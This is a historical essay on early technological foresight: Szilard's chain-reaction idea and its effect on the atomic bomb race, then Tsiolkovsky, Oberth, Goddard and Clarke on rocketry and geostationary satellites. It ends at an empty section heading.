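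Physicists overlooked fission for four years, according to Meitner and Frisch (1939) in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, because every nuclear reaction they knew of chipped off a particle with at most two units of charge, so they assumed that uranium's products must lie close to it in the periodic table. Szilard seems to have trusted the experts on uranium too. A reader who defended him against Wellerstein thinks this was his one real error. Fermi and the Berlin group were asking which elements they had made, while Szilard wanted to know whether extra neutrons came out, and an experiment designed to answer his question could have exposed fission years earlier. The argument is attractive, but nobody can say whether his borrowed equipment would have been good enough.

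### How rare the idea was

Szilard was not the only person to think of a neutron chain reaction before fission was discovered. In 1934 someone asked the Soviet physicist Lev Landau whether nuclear energy was science fiction. Landau said that it appeared to be with charged particles, but that if somebody found "a reaction initiated by neutrons that releases secondary neutrons, one is all set". He did not publish the remark, but Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist, recalled it in a volume published in 1979. In January 1939 John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his laboratory notebook that he had considered a self-perpetuating neutron reaction "since 1932–35". He wrote this the day after confirming fission himself, so the claim deserves some suspicion. Frédéric Joliot-Curie also spoke of explosive chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture, without saying what would carry them.

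Landau's sentence contains both parts of Szilard's central inference, the neutron that starts the reaction and the neutrons it releases. This suggests that the step was not especially hard for a good physicist thinking about the right particle. Szilard stood apart because he took a conditional statement seriously enough to work out the effect of size, file a patent, keep it secret and look for the element for nearly five years.

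### What he had grounds for

Szilard had excellent grounds for claiming that a suitable element would sustain a chain reaction, but almost none for claiming that such an element existed. If no nucleus had released more than one neutron after absorbing one, Rutherford's guess about the future would have been right.

Szilard's general reasoning about the mechanism was correct, since neutrons do carry the reaction and there is a critical size. But he was wrong about the specific components he named, which were beryllium, indium and the heavier neutrons, and he did not foresee fission.

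The danger claim was conditional too. Nuclei were known to hold enormous energy, and simple arithmetic showed that a branching reaction would release it quickly, but how quickly depended on the reaction. If the neutrons came out after a delay of seconds or minutes, as the radiation from artificially radioactive elements does, the material would heat up and come apart long before much of it had reacted. Szilard had no way to rule this out before 1939. He had enough reason to keep the patent secret, because secrecy had few drawbacks and the possible harm was great, but not enough to tell anyone that a bomb was likely.

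Szilard had no basis for predicting when a chain reaction would be achieved, and he gave no date. By the end of 1938, anyone following his results would have seen one candidate element after another fail, and would reasonably have thought a chain reaction less likely than in 1934. That December, Szilard was ready to give up his patent.

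## Whether early warning reduced the danger of nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1945

News of fission reached American physicists in January 1939 and made Szilard's idea of a chain reaction easy to think of. By Ord's account, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at Berkeley, all saw the possibility within about a week. Oppenheimer first offered a proof that uranium could not split. A few hours later he saw the signal of fission on an oscilloscope. Within minutes, according to Badash and colleagues, he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

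Frisch was slower to see that a chain reaction was possible, although he and Meitner had been the first to explain fission. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested one, he concluded that fission could not release enough neutrons, because uranium deposits would otherwise have exploded already. Rutherford had made much the same mistake in 1922. A year after rejecting the idea, Frisch helped to show that a bomb was practical.

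### What Szilard's lead was worth

Szilard's five years of thinking about a chain reaction put him perhaps a few days ahead of other physicists in the physics alone. A bad cold then delayed him in contacting Fermi.

Szilard was much further ahead in knowing to check whether fission gave off extra neutrons. On 25 January, the day before Bohr and Fermi announced fission at a conference in Washington, he was already telling the investment banker Lewis Strauss about atomic bombs. He raised money from friends to rent radium, set up an experiment and found the neutrons. Unlike most of his colleagues, he was also thinking about what Germany might do. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian thought that Szilard's 1934 patent had mostly helped to keep him interested in the subject.

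But Szilard did not foresee the two ideas that made a bomb practical: using fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, and using plutonium. Other people brought him both. At the end of March 1939 he still thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane.

### Fermi's ten per cent

During these weeks Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions, and Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, took Szilard's concerns to Fermi. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, which he put at ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". People who warn of new dangers often retell this exchange.

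The story of this conversation comes from Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, where the remote possibility Fermi was judging is that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. Nobody could have suggested that before the discovery of fission. The retelling on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes straight from the idea of 1933 to this conversation, so a reader could easily suppose, wrongly, that Fermi was judging the idea as it stood then. Fermi arrived in New York only in January 1939, and Badash and colleagues date "Nuts!" to about 1 February. By March several experiments had found the neutrons, so the conversation must fall within about six weeks.

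The date matters because a sceptic in 1934 would have been judging whether some unknown element existed, while Fermi in February 1939 was guessing the result of a measurement that his own laboratory could and did make within weeks. His guess was too low, but Rabi disagreed with him only about what people should do given a one-in-ten chance of something so dangerous.

Szilard later described the same disagreement as one about the word "conservative". Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Ord points out that scientists usually use the word in Fermi's sense and people responsible for safety in Szilard's, so two people can agree on all the evidence and still each think the other reckless.

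Rabi's reply did not settle the matter either. Fermi was convinced only in March, after experiments had detected the neutrons, and even then he wanted to publish. When he met Szilard and Edward Teller to discuss it, they both opposed publication, and he said he would go along with them because this was a democracy.

### Tons or pounds

Whether a chain reaction could be a weapon depended on how much uranium it needed. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons if a shell around the uranium reflected escaping neutrons back. Ord gives these as figures for uranium-235, which looks like a slip, since Perrin was calculating for ordinary uranium oxide. Rudolf Peierls, by then in Birmingham, worked out a better formula that June. He hesitated to publish it, but went ahead because he had become convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium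 was very unlikely.

Peierls had good reason to think so. Only 0.7% of ordinary uranium is uranium-235, which slow neutrons split very easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A fast neutron can split that too, but it usually loses too much energy in collisions first, and then the uranium-238 is likely to absorb it without splitting. One remedy, used in most reactors, is to slow the neutrons with a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water, so that enough of them split uranium-235.

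It makes a very poor bomb, because slow neutrons take too long. A neutron fresh from fission travels at about 20,000 kilometres a second, and a fully slowed one at about 2.2. To cross ten centimetres, they need

fast: 0.1 m ÷ 20,000,000 m/s = 5 billionths of a second

slow: 0.1 m ÷ 2,200 m/s ≈ 45 millionths of a second

Hot uranium flying apart at only one kilometre a second would move 4.5 centimetres while a slow neutron was still travelling, so the lump would break up after releasing very little of its energy.

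The other remedy is to remove the uranium-238. Then very little is left to waste neutrons, the neutrons don't need to be slowed down, and the reaction can finish before the metal moves. In February 1940 Peierls and Frisch, who had also moved to Birmingham, became the first to work out how much uranium this would take. Their answer was "not a matter of tons, but something like a pound or two".

They wrote a secret memorandum for the British government, which set up the MAUD committee to investigate. The committee reported in July 1941. The table compares the early estimates with the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and with the cost of the American programme. The figures are Ord's, except in the last two rows, which use figures Wellerstein gave Grace. Vannevar Bush, who appears in those rows, was the engineer in charge of American wartime research.

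| Estimate | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940: critical mass of uranium-235 | A pound or two | Up to about 25 kg, with a reflector |
| MAUD, 1941: uranium-235 in a bomb | 10 kg | About 51 kg, in 64 kg of enriched uranium |
| MAUD: explosive power | 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons |
| MAUD: plant to make ten bombs a year | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| MAUD: running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million |
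| Bush, late 1942: cost of the whole project | $400 million | About $2 billion |
| Bush: first bombs | End of 1944 or start of 1945 | July 1945 |

Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass by a factor of about 25 or more, mainly because nobody had yet measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, and they assumed this happened more easily than it does. If a neutron has to travel three times as far on average before it splits a nucleus, the critical radius is three times as large, and the critical mass is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as large.

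MAUD's estimate of the plant cost was more than 40 times too low, but that comparison is a little unfair because the American plants produced more uranium. At the end of the war they were making about 300 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, enough for six bombs, while MAUD had in mind 100 kilograms. Per kilogram of yearly output, MAUD's plant cost was about 14 times too low, and so was its running cost. Its estimate of explosive power per kilogram was fairly accurate, at 360 tons of TNT against an actual figure of about 250. Bush was close on the date, but Wellerstein calls this something of a coincidence, because the work did not go the way Bush had planned.

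Apart from Perrin's, nearly all these mistakes made a bomb look easier to build than it was, and this may well be part of the reason governments acted. In 1939 Bohr said that nobody could build one without turning the United States into "one huge factory". The American programme took 0.4% of national output in its most expensive year. If a committee in 1941 had correctly forecast that the plants would cost $870 million, for a weapon nobody had tested, it might have found Bohr's view more persuasive than MAUD's. Frisch and Peierls were right about the mechanism, and that was enough to show that an aircraft could carry a weapon previously expected to need a ship.

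### Secrecy

Szilard's first attempt at secrecy was the patent, and its effect is the easiest to judge. Grace wrote a study of his efforts in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report*, which summarises the study, finds it unclear whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and concludes that the patent did neither. Wellerstein thinks Szilard wanted attention and money for experiments. In 1934 there was hardly anyone to keep the idea from, and the patent played no part when the British took up the subject in 1939.

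The campaign of early 1939 came much closer to working. Szilard and his allies won over most of the people who mattered: the physicists at Columbia and the Carnegie Institution, the editor of the Physical Review, Bohr in Denmark, and Cockcroft and Blackett in England. They could not win over Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris published in March and again on 22 April. The second paper reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. (The right figure is about 2.5, but either is well above one.)

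Governments moved within days. On 24 April Paul Harteck and another Hamburg chemist wrote to the German War Office. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes their opinion that the new physics would "probably make it possible to produce an explosive" of a new kind. By the end of the month, officials meeting in Germany had decided to obtain all the uranium in the country, and the chairman banned its export. On 26 April a British minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure Belgium's uranium. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Igor Tamm told a group of students that a bomb could now destroy a city within a radius of perhaps ten kilometres.

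So Szilard was right about what publication would do, but it is much less likely that he could have prevented it for long. Counting the neutrons was the obvious next experiment, and one refusal anywhere to withhold the results was enough to make them public. Ernest Lawrence wrote after the war that if the Germans had hidden the discovery of fission, Berkeley would have made it within a few weeks, because one of his students was so close to it (letter quoted by Wellerstein, 2014, in reply to a reader in *A bomb without Einstein?*). A German laboratory could presumably have counted neutrons about as quickly. If Joliot-Curie had agreed not to publish, the German programme might have started some months later, possibly after the war had begun.

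Szilard had more success keeping individual results secret. He persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite was a good moderator. German physicists also measured graphite, got a worse result and gave up on it. They used heavy water instead, most of which came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks that keeping the graphite measurement secret probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water.

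That may give secrecy too much credit. Ord himself notes that Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in the Physical Review in 1940, and that the Germans do not seem to have noticed. The German mistake is usually attributed to an incorrect measurement by Walter Bothe, but the real difficulty may have been getting graphite of the necessary purity. The American programme had plenty of it, according to EPJ, a family of physics journals that published a new investigation led by Patrick Park of Princeton. If the Germans could not get graphite that pure, they would have learned from an American paper that they needed it, but they still would not have had any.

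In May 1940 the Princeton physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper and asked whether to withhold it. Turner had worked out that uranium-238, after absorbing a neutron, should turn into a new element, now called plutonium, that fissions like uranium-235. Szilard saw what Turner had missed, that chemists could separate plutonium from uranium far more easily than anyone could separate two kinds of uranium, because plutonium is a different element. Turner delayed publication at Szilard's request.

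Ord counts the delay of Turner's paper as a real success, since publication might have set other countries on the same path, but the dates suggest a smaller one. German physicists had the same idea by July 1940, two months after Turner, so the delay did almost nothing to hold Germany back. The Soviet Union learned of plutonium only in 1943, from its spies. Soviet physicists might have learned of it sooner from Turner's paper, but by then they had overlooked for three years another American paper that openly described how to make the element next to plutonium.

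Secrecy also gave something away. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American names were disappearing from the journals, and correctly guessed why.

Wellerstein still regards the self-censorship as the most important thing Szilard did. It got physicists into the habit of having papers checked before publication, first by each other, then by journals, then by civilian agencies and finally by the army. The people who set this up expected it to be temporary.

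### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, drove to see Albert Einstein at his summer cottage on Long Island. According to Stoff, in *The "Einstein Letter"*, they were in a hurry because Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia, which Szilard took to mean that it was working on a bomb. Germany had in fact begun to organise research that might lead to one. At first they wanted Einstein to warn the Belgians, whose colony in the Congo had rich uranium deposits. The warning became a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, which Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, delivered on 11 October.

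Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt was modest. It described a bomb that a boat might carry into a port, and said that such bombs might well be too heavy for aircraft. It suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep officials informed and help find private funds, and did not ask for public money. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and the army and navy provided $6,000 for graphite and other materials.

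Very little happened for the next two years. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but not likely soon. When the British sent Briggs the MAUD report, he filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the Birmingham laboratory, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and alerted Lawrence. They and others persuaded Bush, who took the work away from the committee. Late in 1942 the work became the Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the bomb. According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before that and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after.

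The letter probably did not start the Manhattan Project, though popular histories often say it did. Wellerstein thinks the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without the letter, because the decisive push came from Britain. Grace also finds no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration. Ord credits Szilard with the largest part in getting the American government involved at all, but agrees that the involvement was slight. In the letter's favour, Wellerstein says the committee may have kept some physicists working on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work.

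Oddly, the warning that mattered most came from Frisch and Peierls, who had little lead time and no history of worrying about the problem. Their warning mattered because it included an estimate of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and because it went to the British government, which was already at war.

### Racing Germany

Frisch later explained that he had gone ahead because the idea was fairly obvious and some German scientists were very probably working on it. The memorandum argued that no shelter would protect a large population against such a bomb, so the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten to use another. It concluded that Britain should build the bomb even if it never meant to attack with it.

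After Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, Szilard told Fermi that the day would go down as a black one in the history of mankind. But in a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics, he also said that the Germans had the knowledge and the people to build a bomb, and could have forced a surrender if they had got it first.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. According to Badash and colleagues, Germany was the only power to enter the war with a military office devoted entirely to fission. In April 1942 its physicists showed that a small reactor assembly could produce more neutrons than went into it, three months before the Americans did. Germany might also have been able to afford a bomb, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States did on the Manhattan Project.

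But Germany was not close to a bomb. About half of the German nuclear physicists whose work was cited before 1933 had emigrated. Those who remained do not seem to have thought of a fast-neutron bomb. After their success in 1942 they didn't ask for a full-scale programme, and the government gave the work a lower priority. They did not try the best reactor layout, lumps of uranium spaced out within the moderator, until February 1945. They never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

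The Allies learned almost none of this until late in the war. Ord is surprised by how little they tried to spy on the programme that had frightened them into starting their own. As a result, he writes, some leading American scientists feared in 1943 that the Germans would poison Allied food supplies with radioactive waste from a reactor, so they began theoretical work on doing it themselves, including choosing which substances the body would absorb best. They stopped once further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try it.

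Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge, generalizes from this in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). Szilard and his colleagues made enormous efforts to beat Germany to the bomb, when Germany was barely trying to build one. Belfield compares their case to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, though it turned out to have only four. He argues that in both cases well-meaning people helped to create the danger because they wrongly believed they were in a race.

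He is right about the facts, but his criticism fits the later years of the project much better than the start. In 1939 or 1940 nobody outside Germany could have known that its programme would fail, and wrongly assuming that it would might have left Hitler with the only bombs. By 1944 the Allies could have found out that it had failed if they had tried harder, and the original reason for the project was gone. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, when he learned that the Germans had given up, but nearly everyone else stayed. So better intelligence would probably not have stopped the project by itself, because by then it had acquired other purposes.

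### What the Soviet Union gained

An Allied programme gave the Soviet Union something to copy. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. Soviet intelligence therefore had it at about the same time as the American scientists whom Briggs had not told about it. In 1943 the spies' information corrected a serious mistake by Soviet physicists, who had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator. Such mixtures do not work with natural uranium, so the physicists had concluded that they could not build a reactor. When they learned that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium, they found the right layout almost at once. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

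Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. The bombing of Hiroshima may have helped it as much as any document from its spies, because it proved that such a bomb could be built. Before that, any government that tried to build one risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in 1949.

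Some of the scientists foresaw a nuclear arms race. Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, to bring the Soviets into some system of control. In 1944 he persuaded Roosevelt to hear him out and send him to Churchill, who rejected the idea. Bush warned of a "secret arms race". On 17 July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman to weigh the danger of an arms race, and not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first made the terms of surrender public and Japan had refused them. The petition went through James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who opposed it, and Truman never saw it. Its main effect was to lead General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories.

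These warnings were about politics, where the signatories had very little influence. In 1939 Szilard had asked officials for something they were inclined to want anyway, but in 1945 he was asking them to hold back a weapon on which they had just spent nearly two billion dollars. Byrnes had told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money.

### What the evidence can settle

Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation", but that this may not have mattered, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Ord credits the atomic scientists with foresight and some notable successes, but thinks they did not obviously make things better overall. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and thinks institutions mattered more than any individual. These views are largely compatible, and none of the three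 writers claims that Szilard's early warning clearly reduced the danger.

Some of the counterfactuals are close to settled. Nothing would have changed without the patent, or without the petition as it was sent, because nobody acted on either. This does not show what Truman would have done if he had read the petition. Without the letter to Roosevelt, the American programme would probably have reached 1942 in much the same state, since according to the records its acceleration had a separate cause. Withholding Turner's paper can have delayed Germany by two months at most.

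The Allied bomb prevented nothing that Germany was about to do. Trying to build it first was still a worthwhile precaution in 1940, because Germany might have built one. But the effort made the Soviet bomb come sooner, and nobody can work out how the Cold War would have gone if that bomb had arrived in, say, 1951. Nor can anyone show that Bohr's plan to share information with the Soviet Union would have worked. Ord points out that the plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies already had most of that information, but neither Bohr nor Churchill knew that.

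The hardest case for the view that early warning reduced the danger is one in which Szilard succeeds earlier. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, thinks that the four-year delay in recognising fission probably altered history. If Szilard had raised his £2,000 in 1934, tested uranium and found the neutrons, Britain might well have ignored him, because it was not yet rearming in earnest. Germany was, and would have had several years of peace in which to work on a bomb. According to a *Physics World* profile, Szilard was later glad that he had not begun his search in Britain, because doing so might have given Germany the bomb first.

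## Spaceflight and communications satellites worked out on paper

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, worked out how to leave the Earth in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*. He wrote it in 1898 and published it in 1903, fifty-four years before the first satellite. Szilard's idea depended on an element that nobody had found, but Tsiolkovsky's main argument relied on Newton's laws and on fuels that chemists already knew how to burn.

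He began by ruling out balloons and cannons. At 27 km the air is about a fiftieth as dense as at the ground, so a small balloon carrying one kilogram of instruments to that height would need an envelope five times lighter than cigarette paper. A giant balloon could reach that height, but no balloon can leave the atmosphere. A cannon 300 metres tall could in principle throw a shell to 300 km, but everything inside would weigh 1,001 times its normal weight during firing. A rocket can build up its speed over several minutes, which a passenger could survive.

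### The rocket equation

A rocket moves by throwing part of its own mass backwards. Suppose it has mass m and throws out a small mass Δm at a speed u relative to itself. The momentum (mass times velocity) that the rocket gains equals the momentum that the exhaust carries away, so

m × Δv = u × Δm

where Δv is the rocket's gain in speed. The gain therefore depends on what fraction of its current mass the rocket throws out. Burning 1% of the mass adds about 1% of the exhaust speed, whether the rocket weighs a thousand tons or one. Adding up all these small gains, from the full mass m₀ to the empty mass m₁, gives the rocket equation:

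change in speed = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

A rocket's change in speed equals its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full mass to its empty mass. (The natural logarithm of a number is the power to which 2.718 must be raised to give that number.) Each time the rocket burns half of its remaining mass, it gains another 0.69 of its exhaust speed. So each equal gain in speed multiplies the starting mass needed by the same factor. A chain reaction also grows by repeated multiplication, but here the multiplication makes the designer's task harder.

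A satellite just above the atmosphere travels at about 7.8 km/s. Air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb cost roughly another 1.6 km/s, so a rocket has to be capable of about 9.4 km/s. Turning the equation around gives the ratio of full mass to empty mass:

exhaust at 3.0 km/s: e^(9.4/3.0) ≈ 23

exhaust at 4.4 km/s: e^(9.4/4.4) ≈ 8.5

The first speed is typical of kerosene burned in oxygen, and the second of hydrogen. With kerosene, about 96% of the rocket must be fuel and oxygen, which leaves 4% for the tanks, engines and cargo. With hydrogen, 12% is left. Black powder, the usual rocket fuel when Tsiolkovsky was writing, gives an exhaust speed of about 1 km/s at best, which makes the ratio about 12,000.

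Tsiolkovsky also explained how a rocket wastes fuel working against gravity. If the engine's thrust only equals the rocket's weight, the rocket hangs motionless until the fuel runs out and then falls "like a stone". Burning the fuel faster wastes less of it, but the greater acceleration requires a sturdier rocket and may injure the passengers.

### Liquid fuels and stages

One way to deal with a ratio of 23 is to raise the exhaust speed, as Tsiolkovsky proposed in 1903. EBSCO's *Tsiolkovsky Proposes Using Liquid Oxygen for Space Travel* notes that he rejected black powder. He looked for the reaction that released the most heat per kilogram of product. Among reactions that produce a gas, the one between hydrogen and oxygen released the most. If all the heat became motion, the exhaust would leave at 5,700 metres per second. To carry enough hydrogen and oxygen, a rocket has to store them as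 liquids.

At that speed, fuel weighing three times as much as the rest of the rocket would bring it almost to orbital speed, and six times as much would bring it almost to escape speed. He admitted that 5,700 m/s was somewhat high. Hydrogen engines reach about 4,400 or 4,500 m/s, and his figures left out the speed lost on the way up, so the fuel for orbit has to weigh about 7.5 times as much as the rest. He was also wrong to hope that chemists would discover lighter elements that would release far more energy, but spaceflight did not need them. He thought the problem would take "a thousand times more work" than he had given it.

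The other way is to drop parts of the rocket as they become useless. A rocket near the end of its burn is mostly empty tank, and accelerating an empty tank wastes fuel. In a staged rocket, a large lower rocket carries a smaller one, falls away when its fuel is gone, and leaves the smaller one to continue. The table shows the effect of staging on a rocket that weighs 100 tons at launch. It assumes that tanks and engines weigh a ninth as much as their fuel, and that two stages each supply half of the 9.4 km/s.

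| Exhaust speed | Stages | Payload in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 km/s | One | None; the rocket falls short of orbit |
| 3.0 km/s | Two | 1.5 tons |
| 4.4 km/s | One | 2.0 tons |
| 4.4 km/s | Two | 7.3 tons |

In the second row, the lower stage burns 79 tons of fuel and drops 9 tons of tanks and engines. The remaining 12 tons then do the same on a smaller scale. The figures for hydrogen are a little too favorable, because liquid hydrogen has such a low density that it needs very large tanks.

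Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculations are for a single rocket, and he did not publish his scheme for stages, which he called rocket trains, until 1929. Robert Goddard, an American physicist, had already patented a staged rocket in 1914, and Hermann Oberth, a German-speaking physicist from Transylvania, had combined stages with liquid fuels in 1923. Oberth's large design had an alcohol rocket at the bottom and a hydrogen rocket on top, so that the denser fuel was where the tanks had to be largest.

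Oberth based *The Rocket into Planetary Space* (1923) on his rejected doctoral thesis and published it at his own expense, according to Davidson's *A Celebration of Hermann Oberth, One of the First Space Pioneers*. The book opens with four statements that he set out to prove: engineers could already build machines that would climb above the atmosphere; with refinement, such machines could stay in space or leave the Earth for good; they could carry people, probably without harm; and building them might be profitable under certain economic conditions, which "might arise within a few decades".

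The first three are claims about what is possible, and the equation provides much of the proof. The fourth is a cautious claim about timing, which the equation cannot help prove. Oberth wrote that he had found no insurmountable engineering difficulty, but that some questions might take years of experiments to settle. He also admitted withholding some of his best solutions because he had no legal protection for them.

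The British mathematician William Moore derived the rocket equation in the 1810s, and Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth each later derived it independently. Tsiolkovsky's article had little influence abroad because hardly anyone outside Russia could read it, and others repeated the work. The equation was not especially hard to derive, but, as with the neutron chain reaction, few people took the result seriously enough to design something based on it.

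### The New York Times on Goddard

In January 1920 the Smithsonian Institution released a paper by Goddard, *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*. It was mostly about sending instruments into the upper air, but he also suggested firing a rocket carrying a small explosive charge at the dark face of the new Moon, so that astronomers could watch for the flash.

The New York Times replied on 13 January with an editorial headed "A Severe Strain on Credulity". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, it accused Goddard of ignoring the need "to have something better than a vacuum against which to react" and of lacking knowledge that high schools teach every day. A longer extract on a University of Graz page shows that the writer mistakenly thought a rocket's explosions would neither speed it up nor keep it going once it had left the air.

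This is an error of physics, and an elementary one. A rocket does not push against the air behind it. Oberth explained why with a sealed vessel full of gas under pressure. The gas pushes equally on opposite walls, so the vessel stays still. If someone cuts a hole in one wall, the gas has less wall to push on at that end, and the push on the opposite wall drives the vessel forward. Nothing in this depends on what is outside, except that outside air gets in the way of the escaping gas and reduces the thrust. (Tsiolkovsky was not quite clear about this himself. He correctly said that air would hinder the exhaust, but he also thought the exhaust might get some support from it.)

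The newspaper published a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon. The newspaper wrote that "further investigation and experimentation" had confirmed Newton's findings. Astronautics Now objects that this implies nobody had established the point until after 1920. The objection is fair, because Newton's laws were more than two centuries old by then, and Goddard had already fired small rocket chambers in a vacuum and described the results in the paper that the editorial mocked.

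Goddard avoided publicity afterwards. According to StarDate, he worked in secret and published little partly because of the editorial. In 1926 he launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket.

### The Astronomer Royal's "utter bilge"

People who collect failed predictions also often quote Richard Woolley, who, unlike the editorial writer, was an expert. When he arrived in London in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, he dismissed talk of interplanetary travel as "utter bilge" and "rather rot". Pharos (1956), a columnist in The Spectator, reported both phrases that week and thought Woolley deserved a medal. Less than two years later, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

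In one common version of the remark, Woolley's predecessor as Astronomer Royal, Harold Spencer Jones, calls space travel "bunk" a few weeks before Sputnik. A letter in Times Higher Education corrects the name and the date, and adds a sentence that the popular versions leave out: "To go to the Moon would cost as much as a major war." The letter also says that Woolley was perfectly aware of the plans to launch small satellites.

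Woolley's estimate of the cost was very good. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, and the Korean War had cost the United States about $30 billion. His mistake was to assume that no government would pay. Supporters of spaceflight did not take his remark to be about money, though. *Going Up* (May 1957), a book review in The Spectator by a member of the British Interplanetary Society, put the Astronomer Royal in a "crackpot fringe" of people who denied that space travel was possible.

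Woolley had given them some reason to. In March 1936 he reviewed a book on rockets for *Nature* and found "difficulties of so fundamental a nature" that he dismissed the idea of rockets in space as "essentially impracticable" (quoted in Darling, *Cleator, P(hilip) E(llaby) (1908–1994)*). That judgement is much harder to defend. He had good grounds for thinking the engineering very difficult, since the best liquid-fuelled rockets of the day had climbed only two or three kilometres. But nothing fundamental stood in the way, and in 1942 a German V-2 climbed to more than 80 km.

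The three dismissals differed in what it took to refute them. Anyone with a physics textbook could have refuted the New York Times in 1920. Refuting Woolley's 1936 view required building better rockets, and refuting his 1956 view required a government to spend a great deal of money.

### The orbit with a 24-hour period

Most early writers on spaceflight were thinking of exploration. Arthur C. Clarke, a 27-year-old Royal Air Force officer, proposed a use that could make money. In 1945 long-distance radio was unreliable because it depended on reflection from the upper atmosphere, and television signals could not be sent that way. A television transmitter served an area about a hundred miles across, and nobody could send television over an ocean. In *Extra-Terrestrial Relays*, Clarke (1945) suggested putting relay stations in space.

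The higher a satellite is, the longer it takes to orbit the Earth. A satellite just above the atmosphere takes about 90 minutes, and the Moon takes 27 days. An orbit somewhere between them takes exactly one day. A satellite in that orbit, moving eastwards above the equator, keeps pace with the turning Earth, so it stays over the same spot and an aerial on the ground can point at it without moving.

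To find the radius r of this orbit, set the pull of gravity equal to the pull needed to keep the satellite moving in a circle. If g is the acceleration of gravity at the ground (9.81 m/s²), R the radius of the Earth (6,371 km) and T the time for one circuit, then

gR²/r² = 4π²r/T²

r³ = gR²T²/4π²

With T = 86,400 seconds, the orbital radius r is about 42,200 km. The satellite is then about 35,900 km above the ground and moves at about 3.07 km/s. The Earth turns once relative to the stars in 23 hours and 56 minutes, and using that more exact period makes the radius nearly 80 km smaller. Clarke gave the radius as 42,000 km.

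Herman Potočnik, a retired captain of the Austro-Hungarian army, described this orbit before Clarke, in a 1929 German book published under the pen name Noordung. In the English edition, Noordung (1995), *The Problem of Space Travel*, the orbit has a radius of 42,300 km and a speed of 3,080 metres per second. Potočnik compared a station there, held up by its own motion, to the top of an enormous imaginary tower. He also worked out how people would live aboard, including the straps on the walls and the difficulty of emptying a bottle. Clarke listed the book among his references, and his own contribution was the relay service.

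Signals travel in straight lines, so a station at that height can reach places up to 81 degrees of arc from the point directly below it, or about 42% of the Earth's surface. Along the equator, one station covers about 162 degrees, so two cover at most 324 of the 360 degrees and leave a gap. Three stations spaced 120 degrees apart cover the whole equator with some overlap. Clarke proposed placing them above longitudes 30° east, 150° east and 90° west. He claimed they would cover the whole globe, which is a slight overstatement because none of them can reach the poles.

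Clarke also estimated the station's power needs and supply, and his figures hold up very well. A station broadcasting to everything below it would need about 1.2 kilowatts, or perhaps only 50 watts, whereas the London television service used about 3 kilowatts to reach an area less than fifty miles in radius. The station would run on sunlight. Clarke calculated that the Earth would block the light for at most 1 hour and 9 minutes a day, during a few weeks around each equinox, so storing enough energy would be easy.

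### What Clarke got wrong

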